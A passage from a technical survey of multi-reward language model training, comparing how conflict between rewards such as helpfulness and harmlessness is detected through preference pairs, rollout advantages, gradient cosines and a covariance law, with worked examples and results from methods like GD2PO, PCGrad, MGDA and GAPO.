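As the number of sampled responses grows, fewer prompts lack a consistent pair. In the 2025 version, with eight samples, every prompt had a consistent pair for two rewards, and 30 prompts lacked one for three. This mostly reflects the number of comparisons, since ten responses make 45 pairs, so it is weak evidence that the rewards seldom conflict. If two rewards are unrelated and have no ties, a prompt lacks a consistent pair only when one reward ranks the responses in exactly the reverse order of the other. The chance of that is 1 in 2 for two responses, 1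 in 24 for four and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten.

Rewards that trade off will still have many consistent pairs. In the earlier example of scores spread over a disc, a response near the edge often beats one in the middle on both rewards. Unless the rewards disagree on every pair, sampling enough responses will produce a consistent pair for at least some prompts. Xu, Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that the better response in a consistent pair may be poor on both rewards.

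A stricter search gives better evidence of whether the rewards trade off. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Its method has the model write a new response that beats both members of a conflicting pair on every reward. If the model finds one and the scores are right, neither original response was the best available, so the conflict on that pair did not show a genuine trade-off for that prompt. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed.

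### Opposite signs on one rollout

*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels single rollouts as conflicting or not during reinforcement learning. It computes a separate advantage for each reward using GRPO's formula, including the division by the standard deviation. This step comes from GDPO, an earlier method that then adds up the advantages. Under GD2PO's hard rule, a rollout conflicts if one of its advantages is positive and another is negative. GD2PO sets the total advantage of such a rollout to zero, and scales down the update for prompts that lose many rollouts.

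A softer rule measures how much of the signal remains after opposing advantages cancel:

ratio = |sum of w_i A_i| / sum of |w_i A_i|

The ratio is 1 if all the advantages have the same sign and 0 if they cancel exactly. For advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 with equal weights, it is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. Liu and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 0.8, so they would discard this rollout. For +1.0 and −0.1, the ratio is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so the softer rule keeps that rollout, but the hard rule discards it.

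Liu and colleagues argue that cancellation dilutes the training signal. But a weighted sum should also give a total of +0.2 to a rollout that is good on one reward and nearly as bad on the other. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether discarding such rollouts helps.

They first tested this on tool calling, using the API-Bank benchmark and rewards for correct calls and long reasoning. The hard rule's accuracy was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points above the better of GRPO and GDPO on each of three models. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On the smallest model, accuracy over five runs averaged 53.0% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, against 51.5% and 3.2 points for GRPO. All the methods scored close to the maximum for length, so the hard rule made more correct calls with almost no loss of length.

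With a third reward added, for format, the softer rule had the highest accuracy on all three models, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard rule is too coarse with more rewards, because a rollout is then more likely to have a slightly negative advantage on at least one of them.

On helpfulness and safety, the hard rule raised the average score over GDPO's from 5.60 to 5.70 on a Qwen model and from 5.76 to 5.81 on a Llama model. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the final scores. The Qwen runs used four rollouts per prompt. With eight, GDPO reached 5.70 without filtering and the hard rule reached 5.72, so doubling the rollouts helped GDPO about as much as filtering had.

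A direct test of the ratio also found a modest effect. Liu and colleagues trained one model on the half of each prompt's rollouts with the highest ratios and another on the half with the lowest. The first reached 61.8% accuracy on tool calls and the second 60.7%, compared with 61.6% for GDPO, which used all the rollouts. The rollouts with the most conflict were evidently still useful for training.

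Liu and colleagues also tracked the share of conflicting rollouts. It fell quickly for some models on tool calls but persisted on helpfulness and safety. They attribute this persistence to a lasting tension between those two goals, but persistence alone is weak evidence of tension because the signs are relative to the group average. Even two unrelated rewards would keep disagreeing on about half of all rollouts.

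### The same response can change its label

Because the signs depend on the group average, a rollout's label depends on which other rollouts the policy happened to produce. The four answers to the dog question average 5.75 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. Response C, the instructions for sedating the dog, is above average for helpfulness and below average for harmlessness, with advantages of +0.42 and −1.73. Its ratio is 0.61, so both the hard rule and the softer rule at 0.8 discard it, even though its total advantage of −1.31 would have made the sedative instructions less likely.

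If we replace the refusal, D, with a second answer that scores the same as A, the average helpfulness score rises to 7.75. Responses B and C haven't changed, but C is now below average on both rewards and no longer conflicts. B, the two sentences of good advice, was above average on both but is now less helpful than average, so it does conflict.

In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues measured how often a response's label changes with the rollouts it is compared with. They fixed four responses to each of 128 tool-calling prompts and varied the other rollouts in the group. When the group grew from 4 to 64, the labels changed for 16% of the fixed responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Replacing the other rollouts while keeping the group at 4 changed 9% of labels with two rewards and 16% with three. In groups of 64, it changed 5% and 6%. Larger groups give more stable labels, but many training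 runs use small ones.

They also examined the responses that GD2PO discarded over 200 training steps. With two rewards, it discarded roughly 9% of all rollouts, and 23% of those exactly matched the correct tool calls. With three rewards, it discarded roughly 14%, of which 27% were exact matches. A correct call with brief reasoning, for example, can be above average for correctness and below average for length. Discarding it removes a direct example of the behavior the correctness reward is meant to teach.

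### Comparing rollouts with each other

GPDPO keeps GD2PO's filter but compares discarded rollouts with others for the same prompt to recover some of the lost information. It finds pairs in which one rollout Pareto-dominates the other, and dominance depends only on the scores of those two rollouts. In the original dog group, the hard rule discards C and D, but A dominates both on helpfulness and harmlessness.

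For each such pair, GPDPO adds the loss

−log σ(β(u_better − u_worse))

where u is the average change in log-probability per token since the policy produced the rollout. This loss updates only the discarded rollouts, and any retained rollout in the pair serves as a fixed point of comparison. In the dog example, it would lower the probability of C and D relative to A, which restores a push away from the sedative instructions.

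Xu, Chen and colleagues found that when they used two rewards, 88% of discarded responses dominated or were dominated by at least one of the other three responses. With three rewards, the figure was 87%. In the two-reward case, 88% of the dominance relations were between responses that tied on one reward, and 56% were between equally correct responses of different lengths. More than half of the recovered comparisons could therefore teach the model only to reason at greater length.

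The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls on API-Bank.

| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO was best in all four settings. On the larger model, GD2PO did worse than GRPO in both settings, so filtering alone was not reliably better than no filtering. Each figure comes from one training run and 597 questions. The choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about two points, and most of the differences are no larger than that.

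Xu, Chen and colleagues also ranked the pairs by total score instead of Pareto dominance, and accuracy on the smaller model with two rewards fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. This supports their view that agreement between the rewards matters and that extra comparisons alone don't explain the gain, though each result again comes from a single run.

### Does the share of conflicting pairs predict a trade-off?

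Tsoi and Dönmez tested this by measuring the conflict rate in a dataset and then training models with MODPO at several weights. They excluded ties. The table shows the weights at which training improved both helpfulness and the second reward.

| Second reward | Dataset | Conflicting pairs | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 3% | all |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 7% | all |
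| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20% | two of five |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 23% | one |
| Concision (verbosity reversed) | HelpSteer | 77% | none |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 16% | none |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18% | none |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19% | none |

The conflict rate predicted the results well on HelpSteer, which people rated, but not on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. The models trained on UltraFeedback wrote very long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words for some models. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with settings that discourage repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, and the results came closer to what the low conflict rates had predicted. The apparent trade-off therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the new answers were better or only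 scored higher because the reward model penalizes repetition.

These results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that a conflict rate of a few percent is reassuring and that a rate near 80% is a reason to expect a trade-off. Rates around 20% were sometimes followed by improvement on both rewards and sometimes not. A label on a single pair or rollout shows even less about the rewards themselves, because an unsampled response might do well on both.

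The share of conflicting pairs also depends on the number of rewards. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, call a pair conflicting if any two rewards disagree on it. Among the pairs their method selected for training, 50–60% conflicted in a dataset with two rewards and 58–80% in one with five. If the rewards were unrelated, we would expect 50% and 94%, so the higher figures for five rewards don't mean that those rewards conflict more.

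### What filtering out conflicts can cost

Vu and colleagues compared training with and without conflicting pairs, using the same number of labels. Excluding the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drop was largest for two of the models on helpfulness and harmlessness, and small on the datasets with more rewards. As in the GD2PO experiments, reward models supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

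They explain the result by how much training on a pair can still change the policy. Suppose the first response in a pair has an 80% chance of being preferred for helpfulness and a 30% chance for harmlessness. A DPO-trained policy implies a single preference probability for the pair, so it must differ from at least one of these figures by 25 percentage points or more. Training on the label for that reward will therefore still change the policy. When the rewards agree on a pair, training on it stops changing the policy once the policy agrees too. This argument doesn't show that the changes are beneficial, since updates for the two rewards can cancel.

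This seems to contradict the experiment by Xu, Tong and colleagues, in which inconsistent pairs greatly damaged harmlessness. But they labeled every pair for helpfulness, so each conflicting pair pushed the policy toward the less harmless response. Vu and colleagues chose which reward to ask about for each pair, so a conflicting pair could also push the policy toward the more harmless one.

Filtering also removes the information needed to choose between good options. In the example about siblings, the first answer is the most helpful and the third is the most harmless, so both are Pareto-optimal among the three. A consistency filter discards the comparison between them, leaving no data on which to prefer. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this effect in a synthetic test with a known Pareto front, where policies trained only on non-conflicting pairs missed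 large parts of it.

A developer can instead keep some of the conflicting pairs. When Xu, Tong and colleagues added mildly inconsistent pairs to their UltraFeedback data at a proportion of 10%, the win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. At 20%, the win rate rose to 74.3% and the harmless rate fell to 75.0%.

Another option is to give conflicting pairs less weight. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) derives a critical value for their average weight in DPO, where pairs without conflict have a weight of 1:

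ρ* = (1 − p)μ / (pκ)

Here p is the share of conflicting pairs, κ is how strongly they push a protected score down, and μ is how strongly the other pairs push it up. The upward push is stronger if the average weight on the conflicting pairs is below ρ*. With μ = κ and 40% of pairs in conflict, ρ* is 1.5, so ordinary DPO already protects the score and there is no reason to discard any pairs. With 60% in conflict, ρ* is about 0.67, so reducing the weight of the conflicting pairs by a little more than a third is enough.

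## What do gradient measures of conflict detect?

Labels on single rollouts and preference pairs miss much of what training does. Every response comes from the same parameters, so a step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. A gradient includes these side effects, so many researchers compare the gradients of two rewards to see whether they conflict.

A language model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its probabilities. The gradient g_i of reward i lists, for each parameter, the rate at which J_i changes as that parameter increases. A small change d to the parameters changes J_i by about the dot product g_i · d, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

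Nobody can compute g_i exactly, because J_i is an average over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from rollouts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, write GRPO's estimate for one prompt as

g = (1/G) × sum over the G rollouts of A_k × ∇log π(y_k)

where A_k is the advantage of rollout k and ∇log π(y_k) is the gradient of its log-probability. With several rewards, the rollouts and their log-probability gradients stay the same and only the advantages differ. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, estimate one gradient per reward in this way and apply a clipping rule to each reward separately.

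The cosine similarity of two gradients is

cos = (g1 · g2) / (|g1| × |g2|)

where |g| is the length of g. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step along either one lowers the other reward.

In a simple case, the cosine between two rewards' gradients equals the correlation between their scores. Suppose a model has just one adjustable number for each of the four answers to the dog question, and each answer currently has a 25% chance. The gradients for helpfulness and concision then have a cosine of −0.83, the same as the correlation between the two scores. In a large model, the cosine equals the correlation between the two rewards' advantages if the rollouts' log-probability gradients have a common part and their remaining parts are equally long and at right angles to each other. The common part drops out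 because the advantages sum to zero, as Zhu and colleagues point out. In a real network the remaining parts overlap, since training on one response affects similar ones, and the gradients reflect this overlap while the correlation does not.

### Why a negative cosine can be harmless

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are g1 = (1, 0) for helpfulness and g2 = (−0.5, 1) for concision. Their dot product is −0.5 and their cosine is about −0.45, so training on concision alone would lower helpfulness. But the sum of the gradients, (0.5, 1), has a dot product of 0.5 with g1 and 0.75 with g2, so a small step along the sum raises both rewards.

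If the developer scores concision from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10, the concision gradient becomes (−1.5, 3) and the cosine is still −0.45. The sum is now (−0.5, 3), and a step along it lowers helpfulness.

In general, with weights w1 and w2, a small step along the weighted sum raises helpfulness if

w1 × |g1| > −cos × w2 × |g2|

and it raises concision if the same holds with 1 and 2 exchanged. At a cosine of −0.45, both rewards rise unless one weighted gradient is more than about 2.2 times as long as the other. With the longer concision gradient, any weight on helpfulness between 60% and 88% works. Gradients of equal weighted length raise both rewards unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

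The cosine between two rewards' gradients shows how much joint training slows progress on each reward. If the gradients have equal length, a step along their sum raises each reward at √((1 + cos)/2) times the rate of an equally long step on that reward alone. That is 52% at a cosine of −0.45 and 10% at −0.98. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) describes the same pattern with more tasks, where the average cosine between an existing method's update and the task gradients quickly approaches zero as conflict grows. The paper's modified update loses alignment more slowly.

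### Combining gradients that conflict

The main methods for handling conflict come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. PCGrad, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, acts when the dot product is negative. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g1′ = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) × g2

and likewise for g2. With g2 = (−1.5, 3), this gives g1′ = (0.8, 0.4) and g2′ = (0, 3). Their sum, (0.8, 3.4), raises both rewards. PCGrad would also change the shorter pair of gradients, although their plain sum already raises both.

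Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012, and Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun adapted it to neural networks in 2018. MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. When all the weights are positive, a small step along this vector raises every reward by the same amount. In the example, MGDA puts 84% of the weight on g1 and gets (0.59, 0.49). *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shortest gradient has the most influence on the result, even if its reward has little left to gain.

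If the shortest average is zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no direction raises every reward to a first approximation. With two nonzero gradients, this happens when they point in exactly opposite directions. Li and colleagues note that every Pareto-optimal solution is stationary, but a stationary solution may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, a policy that always refuses the dog question has zero gradients for helpfulness and tone, because all its rollouts are the same. It is therefore stationary, even though always giving response B would raise both rewards.

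Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from Bo Liu and colleagues in 2021, stays closer to the average gradient g0. Among the directions within a distance c × |g0| of g0, it picks the one that maximizes the smallest gain across the rewards. In our example, with c = 0.4, it changes the update from the average gradient, (−0.25, 1.5), to (0.36, 1.5).

The table compares the methods on g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−1.5, 3). The changes are per unit of step length, for very small steps.

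| Method | Weight on helpfulness | Change in helpfulness | Change in concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50% | −0.16 | +3.21 |
| PCGrad | 69% | +0.23 | +2.58 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 69% | +0.23 | +2.57 |
| Weighted sum, 3 to 1 | 75% | +0.45 | +2.01 |
| MGDA | 84% | +0.77 | +0.77 |

Each method amounts to choosing weights for this step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves this for PCGrad in general. The weights can change from step to step, which is the only advantage these methods can have over a fixed weighted sum.

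Developers still use PCGrad's ideas. *GTA* (2025) trains language models to classify text with a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss, and drops the supervised loss when the two gradients have a negative cosine. *ACE-SQL* (2026) applies PCGrad to a model that answers database questions by learning both to retrieve the relevant columns and to generate the query.

### Do these methods beat a weighted sum?

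Two studies from 2022 argue that methods that adjust task gradients, such as PCGrad and MGDA, usually don't outperform a plain sum of the task losses. Kurin and colleagues compared these two and several other methods with the plain sum on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks. They tuned standard regularization, which limits overfitting, for the plain sum as well. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On a dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week.

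Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods sometimes help because they act as regularizers. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much longer and training on their plain sum would continue. Stopping early can reduce overfitting, but a developer can get the same benefit with less computation.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese and changed French's share of the training data from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing its weight. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all ended on the front that these fixed weights had produced. In most runs, the weights these methods chose hardly changed during training.

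For translation from English to French and Romanian, one fixed mixture did better on both languages than any of the special methods. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used that time to train a model with four times as many layers, the larger model did better on both languages at every weighting.

Xin and colleagues also explain why earlier papers might have reported gains. Many researchers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin's team found that results varied six to seven times as much across those rates as across random seeds. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore can't show that a new method is better if the baseline's learning rate was poor.

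Neither study tested language models with several rewards on one response, and theory doesn't rule out an advantage there. Sweeping the weights is certain to find the whole Pareto front only if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and neural network losses aren't. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Yuzheng Hu and others, who argue that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions. However, *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts are rare when language models pretrain on several languages, so PCGrad performs much like ordinary data mixing.

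### Results on language models with several rewards

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power p of its length, then applies MGDA. With two rewards and p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so their shortest average is the midpoint and GAPO adds them together, whatever their cosine. In our example, this puts 77% of the weight on helpfulness.

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety preferences, to train Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward models used in training also gave the final scores.

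| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO beat MGDA on both rewards, so the improvement came from rebalancing the gradient lengths. Li and colleagues also compared P-GAPO, a version with adjustable weights, with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. P-GAPO mostly did better with weights of 40% or 60% on helpfulness, while the weighted sum did slightly better with 20% or 80%. Because only P-GAPO equalizes the gradient lengths, the same weight has a different effect in each method, and a fair comparison requires each method's whole Pareto front.

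*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids separate gradients. It replaces each gradient in MGDA's problem with an advantage, which is a single number, and sets negative advantages to zero. The combined advantage is then the smallest of the separate ones, so PAMA reinforces a response only if it is better than expected on every reward. This resembles GD2PO's filter, but PAMA also does not directly discourage a response that is worse than expected on every reward.

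He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their proof treats the policy as a single probability. Stationarity requires one set of weights that makes the gradients cancel over all responses together. If PAMA's formula gives zero for a response, that means only that one of the response's advantages was zero or negative.

In their smallest experiment, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model wrote film reviews with rewards for positive sentiment and length. Over eight runs, PAMA averaged 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, against 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. With LLaMA-2 7B and rewards for harmlessness and length, the result was less clear:

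| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA on advantages | −0.28 | 9.08 |

He and Maghsudi describe PAMA as balancing the two rewards best, but no method in this table dominates another. The three results, each from a single run, could all lie on one Pareto front, and a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have matched PAMA.

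*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which applies CAGrad to preference pairs. Each objective has its own DPO loss, and the developer's weights replace CAGrad's equal weights. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could shift the step too far toward an objective with a low weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight, then restore the correction to its full length. With two objectives, the cap changes the correction's direction only if both objectives contribute to it.

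The RACO experiments trained Qwen and Llama models on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with preferences for quality and for brevity. The two preferences disagreed on 60% of the pairs. Across five weightings, RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and brevity than a weighted sum of losses or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When quality had 80% of the weight, only RACO also improved brevity on Llama. The cap made the most difference at such uneven weights.

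On helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge that prioritized harmlessness compared RACO's responses with those of the other two methods. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% across models and weightings. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about five points, so several comparisons are close to a tie.

RACO's convergence theorem shows that any policy on which training settles is a stationary point of the weighted loss, so training on a weighted sum with the same weights could in principle stop at the same policy. RACO's gains over the weighted sum would then have to come from reaching a better stationary point or making more progress in a limited number of steps. Chen and colleagues also chose c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a fair test needs equally careful tuning of the weighted sum.

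Fang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, ORPG, uses PCGrad's projection when the cosine between the two gradients is negative. When the cosine is positive, ORPG shifts some weight from the longer gradient to the shorter one. They averaged the scores over three runs.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
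|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The cosine was positive for most of training, and the runs with the plain sum and PCGrad recorded no conflicts. PCGrad therefore did exactly what the plain sum did, and the small difference between them is random variation. Most of ORPG's gain came from rebalancing gradients that did not conflict. This is evidence against equal weights, but a weighted sum that favored the shorter gradient might do as well as ORPG. All the runs stopped after 100 steps, so ORPG may have learned faster without reaching a better end point.

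Projection mattered more in mathematics, where Fang and colleagues rewarded both correctness and brevity. They gave correctness priority by using projection to remove only the part of the length gradient that opposed the correctness gradient. The full method was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the version without projection.

### Errors in measuring the cosine

A cosine can be meaningless when there are few rollouts. If a batch has only two rollouts for one prompt, the cosine is exactly +1 or −1, as a correlation would be, unless the two rollouts tie on one of the rewards.

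An analyst can measure the noise by estimating one reward's gradient twice, from separate random batches. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.05, each is mostly noise. Noise shrinks cosines toward zero, as it does correlations. If two rewards both have gradient estimates this noisy, an observed cosine of −0.02 between them, also from separate batches, would correspond to a true cosine of about −0.4.

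The batches used to compare gradients must contain the same kinds of prompt. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows why, using models that predict molecular properties. Gradient cosines matched the measured relationships between tasks well (r = 0.94) when all the tasks used the same molecules. The match got steadily worse as the tasks shared fewer molecules, because the cosines increasingly reflected differences between the molecules. Measuring helpfulness on cooking questions and harmlessness on weapons requests would cause the same problem.

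Cosines are also hard to interpret in very large models, because unrelated gradients produce values near zero. Two random directions among 7 billion parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compared the gradient for an added task with that for ordinary text on selected neurons. The average cosine was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost zero in one with 1 billion. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, logic and code. The log-probability gradients of different tasks had cosines of about 0.001 in reinforcement learning and about 0.1 in supervised training.

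But these comparisons involve different inputs. Two rewards on the same rollouts share log-probability gradients, so the cosine between the rewards' gradients needn't be small in a large model. Not every pair of tasks becomes orthogonal, either. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured an average cosine of −0.13 between the gradients for understanding images and generating them, and the conflict lasted through most of training. In *ACE-SQL*, the share of negative cosines between the two roles also stayed high. That share is hard to interpret by itself, though, because noise around a true cosine of zero would make half of the measurements negative.

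Many researchers measure only part of the gradient to save compute and memory. Each reward needs its own backward pass, the computation that finds a gradient, and a full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Li and colleagues therefore used only the last layer's gradient in GAPO.

The cosine between two rewards' gradients can have a different sign when we compute it over only some of the parameters. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1), the full cosine is +0.32. If the last layer contains only the first parameter, the cosine for that layer is −1. Even the full cosine depends on the units of the parameters. Measuring the first parameter in units twice as large changes neither the model nor the rewards, but it doubles that parameter's gradient entries, so the gradients become (2, 1) and (−1, 1) and the cosine becomes −0.32.

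This matters because most developers train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step. Fang and colleagues note that projection protects correctness only before regularization and the optimizer alter the update. Taking the dot product of a reward's gradient with the actual change in the parameters is a safer way to tell whether a step hurts that reward.

### What the gradient leaves out

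Even an exact gradient describes only a very small step from the current policy. In the earlier example, one response is best on both rewards, but the policy rarely gives it. The two gradients still have a cosine of −0.94 if the model has one adjustable number per response.

Gradient measures can also miss a trade-off that exists. In the earlier example of scores spread over a disc, a policy that starts at the center has gradients at right angles in the same simple kind of model, but the rewards trade off at the edge. In a 2026 experiment, accuracy fell during training even though the gradients did not conflict, so developers need to track the rewards themselves as well as the cosine.

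## Does covariance with the combined reward predict which part will fall?

Calculating a separate gradient for every reward takes a lot of compute. Lu and Jiang derived a measure that takes less and needs only the scores of the rollouts. It is the covariance between one reward and the combined score among responses to the same prompt. A small enough step of the kind they analyze raises that reward if the covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative.

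### Deriving the covariance law

The derivation starts from the step that maximizes the expected combined score minus KL/η. Write p(y) for the current probability of response y, s(y) for its combined score and s̄ for the average score. The step changes the probability to

p_new(y) = p(y) × exp(η s(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For small η, exp(η s(y)) is about 1 + η s(y) and Z is about 1 + η s̄. Dividing the first by the second gives

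p_new(y) ≈ p(y) × (1 + η(s(y) − s̄))

so a response gains probability in proportion to how far it scores above average. Multiplying each response's change in probability by its score on reward i, and adding up, gives

change in J_i ≈ η × sum of p(y) × r_i(y) × (s(y) − s̄) = η × Cov(r_i, s)

with an error of order η². For a set of prompts, the change is η times the average of the covariances within each prompt. A covariance pooled over all the responses would mix in differences between prompts, as a pooled correlation does.

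In the dog example, the combined score has a covariance of 1.19 with helpfulness and −0.875 with concision. With η = 0.16, the law predicts a change of +0.19 in helpfulness and −0.14 in concision. The exact changes are +0.19 and −0.13.

When the combined score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_i, s) = w_i × Var(r_i) + sum over the other rewards of w_j × Cov(r_i, r_j)

The first part, which comes from the reward's own variance, is never negative, so a reward always contributes to its own improvement. Concision has a variance of 9.5 and covariances of −7.5 with helpfulness, 0 with harmlessness and −5.5 with tone. These add up to −3.5. Each reward has a weight of a quarter, so concision's covariance with the combined reward is −0.875. If concision had more than about 1.4 times the weight of each other reward, the first step would raise it.

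With two rewards, the condition for one to rise is the same as in the section on gradients, except that the correlation replaces the cosine and standard deviations replace gradient lengths. A reward with a large spread can therefore dominate the others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a related formula for uncorrelated rewards in GRPO, in which each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have variances of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.41 and 0.91.

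### The link to natural gradients

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but a natural gradient step limits how much the policy's probabilities change, so it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters.

Suppose again that the model has one adjustable number per response, and that each probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The ordinary gradient of the expected combined score has the entry p(y) × (s(y) − s̄) for response y. The natural gradient removes the factor p(y), leaving s(y) − s̄. Adding η times this to each response's number multiplies its probability by exp(η s(y)), apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is exactly the step in the covariance law. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) states the same formula and treats it as a known property of natural gradients.

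An ordinary gradient gives common responses more weight, so a reward can move in the opposite direction from the one its covariance predicts. In the earlier example, three responses score (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With weights of 0.53 and 0.47, the second reward has a covariance of +0.009 with the combined score. A small natural gradient step therefore raises the second reward, but a small ordinary gradient step lowers it.

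Neither calculation is exact for a real language model, because its responses share parameters and its optimizer is usually Adam. Clipping is less of a problem. Lu and Jiang prove that a predicted improvement still occurs with clipping if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

### A reward can fall and then recover

In the same example, suppose a developer gives the first reward a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The three responses have combined scores of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The covariance of the second reward with the combined score is 0.25 × 0.2475 − 0.75 × 0.2025 = −0.09, so the second reward starts to fall. Because the scores stay the same during training, the result depends only on the sum of the step sizes.

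| Cumulative step size | First reward | Second reward | Covariance of second reward with combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | −0.065 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.41 | +0.002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | +0.049 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | +0.007 |

At first, most of the change is a shift from (0,1) to (1,0), which lowers the second reward. Once (0,1) is rare, most of the change is a shift from (1,0) to (1,1), which has a higher combined score. The second reward then recovers, passes its starting value at a cumulative step size of about 6.7, and approaches 1.

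Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with only two responses, one better for a given reward and the other better for the combined score. The covariance then keeps the same sign, and the reward falls until the policy always gives the response that is worse for that reward. Adding a third response that is good on both rewards makes a recovery possible.

A local conflict is therefore not necessarily a trade-off; whether it is one depends on the KL budget. At a cumulative step size of 3, the policy has a KL divergence of 0.28 from its starting point. Within that budget, equal weights would have raised both rewards to 0.69, but no policy would have beaten both 0.87 on the first and 0.41 on the second. With the earlier budget of about 2.3, the trade-off disappears, so more training would have reversed the loss seen at a step size of 3.

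### Testing the law on language models

Lu and Jiang trained models on six datasets: MATH-500 and GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following precise instructions, MBPP for short programs, PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and XSum for summaries. Each reward was between 0 and 1, and simple rules computed almost all of them. On MATH-500, accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct. Clarity is 1 if the response puts an answer in a box and shows its steps, for instance with two list items or the words "first" and "then". Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average training rollout so far.

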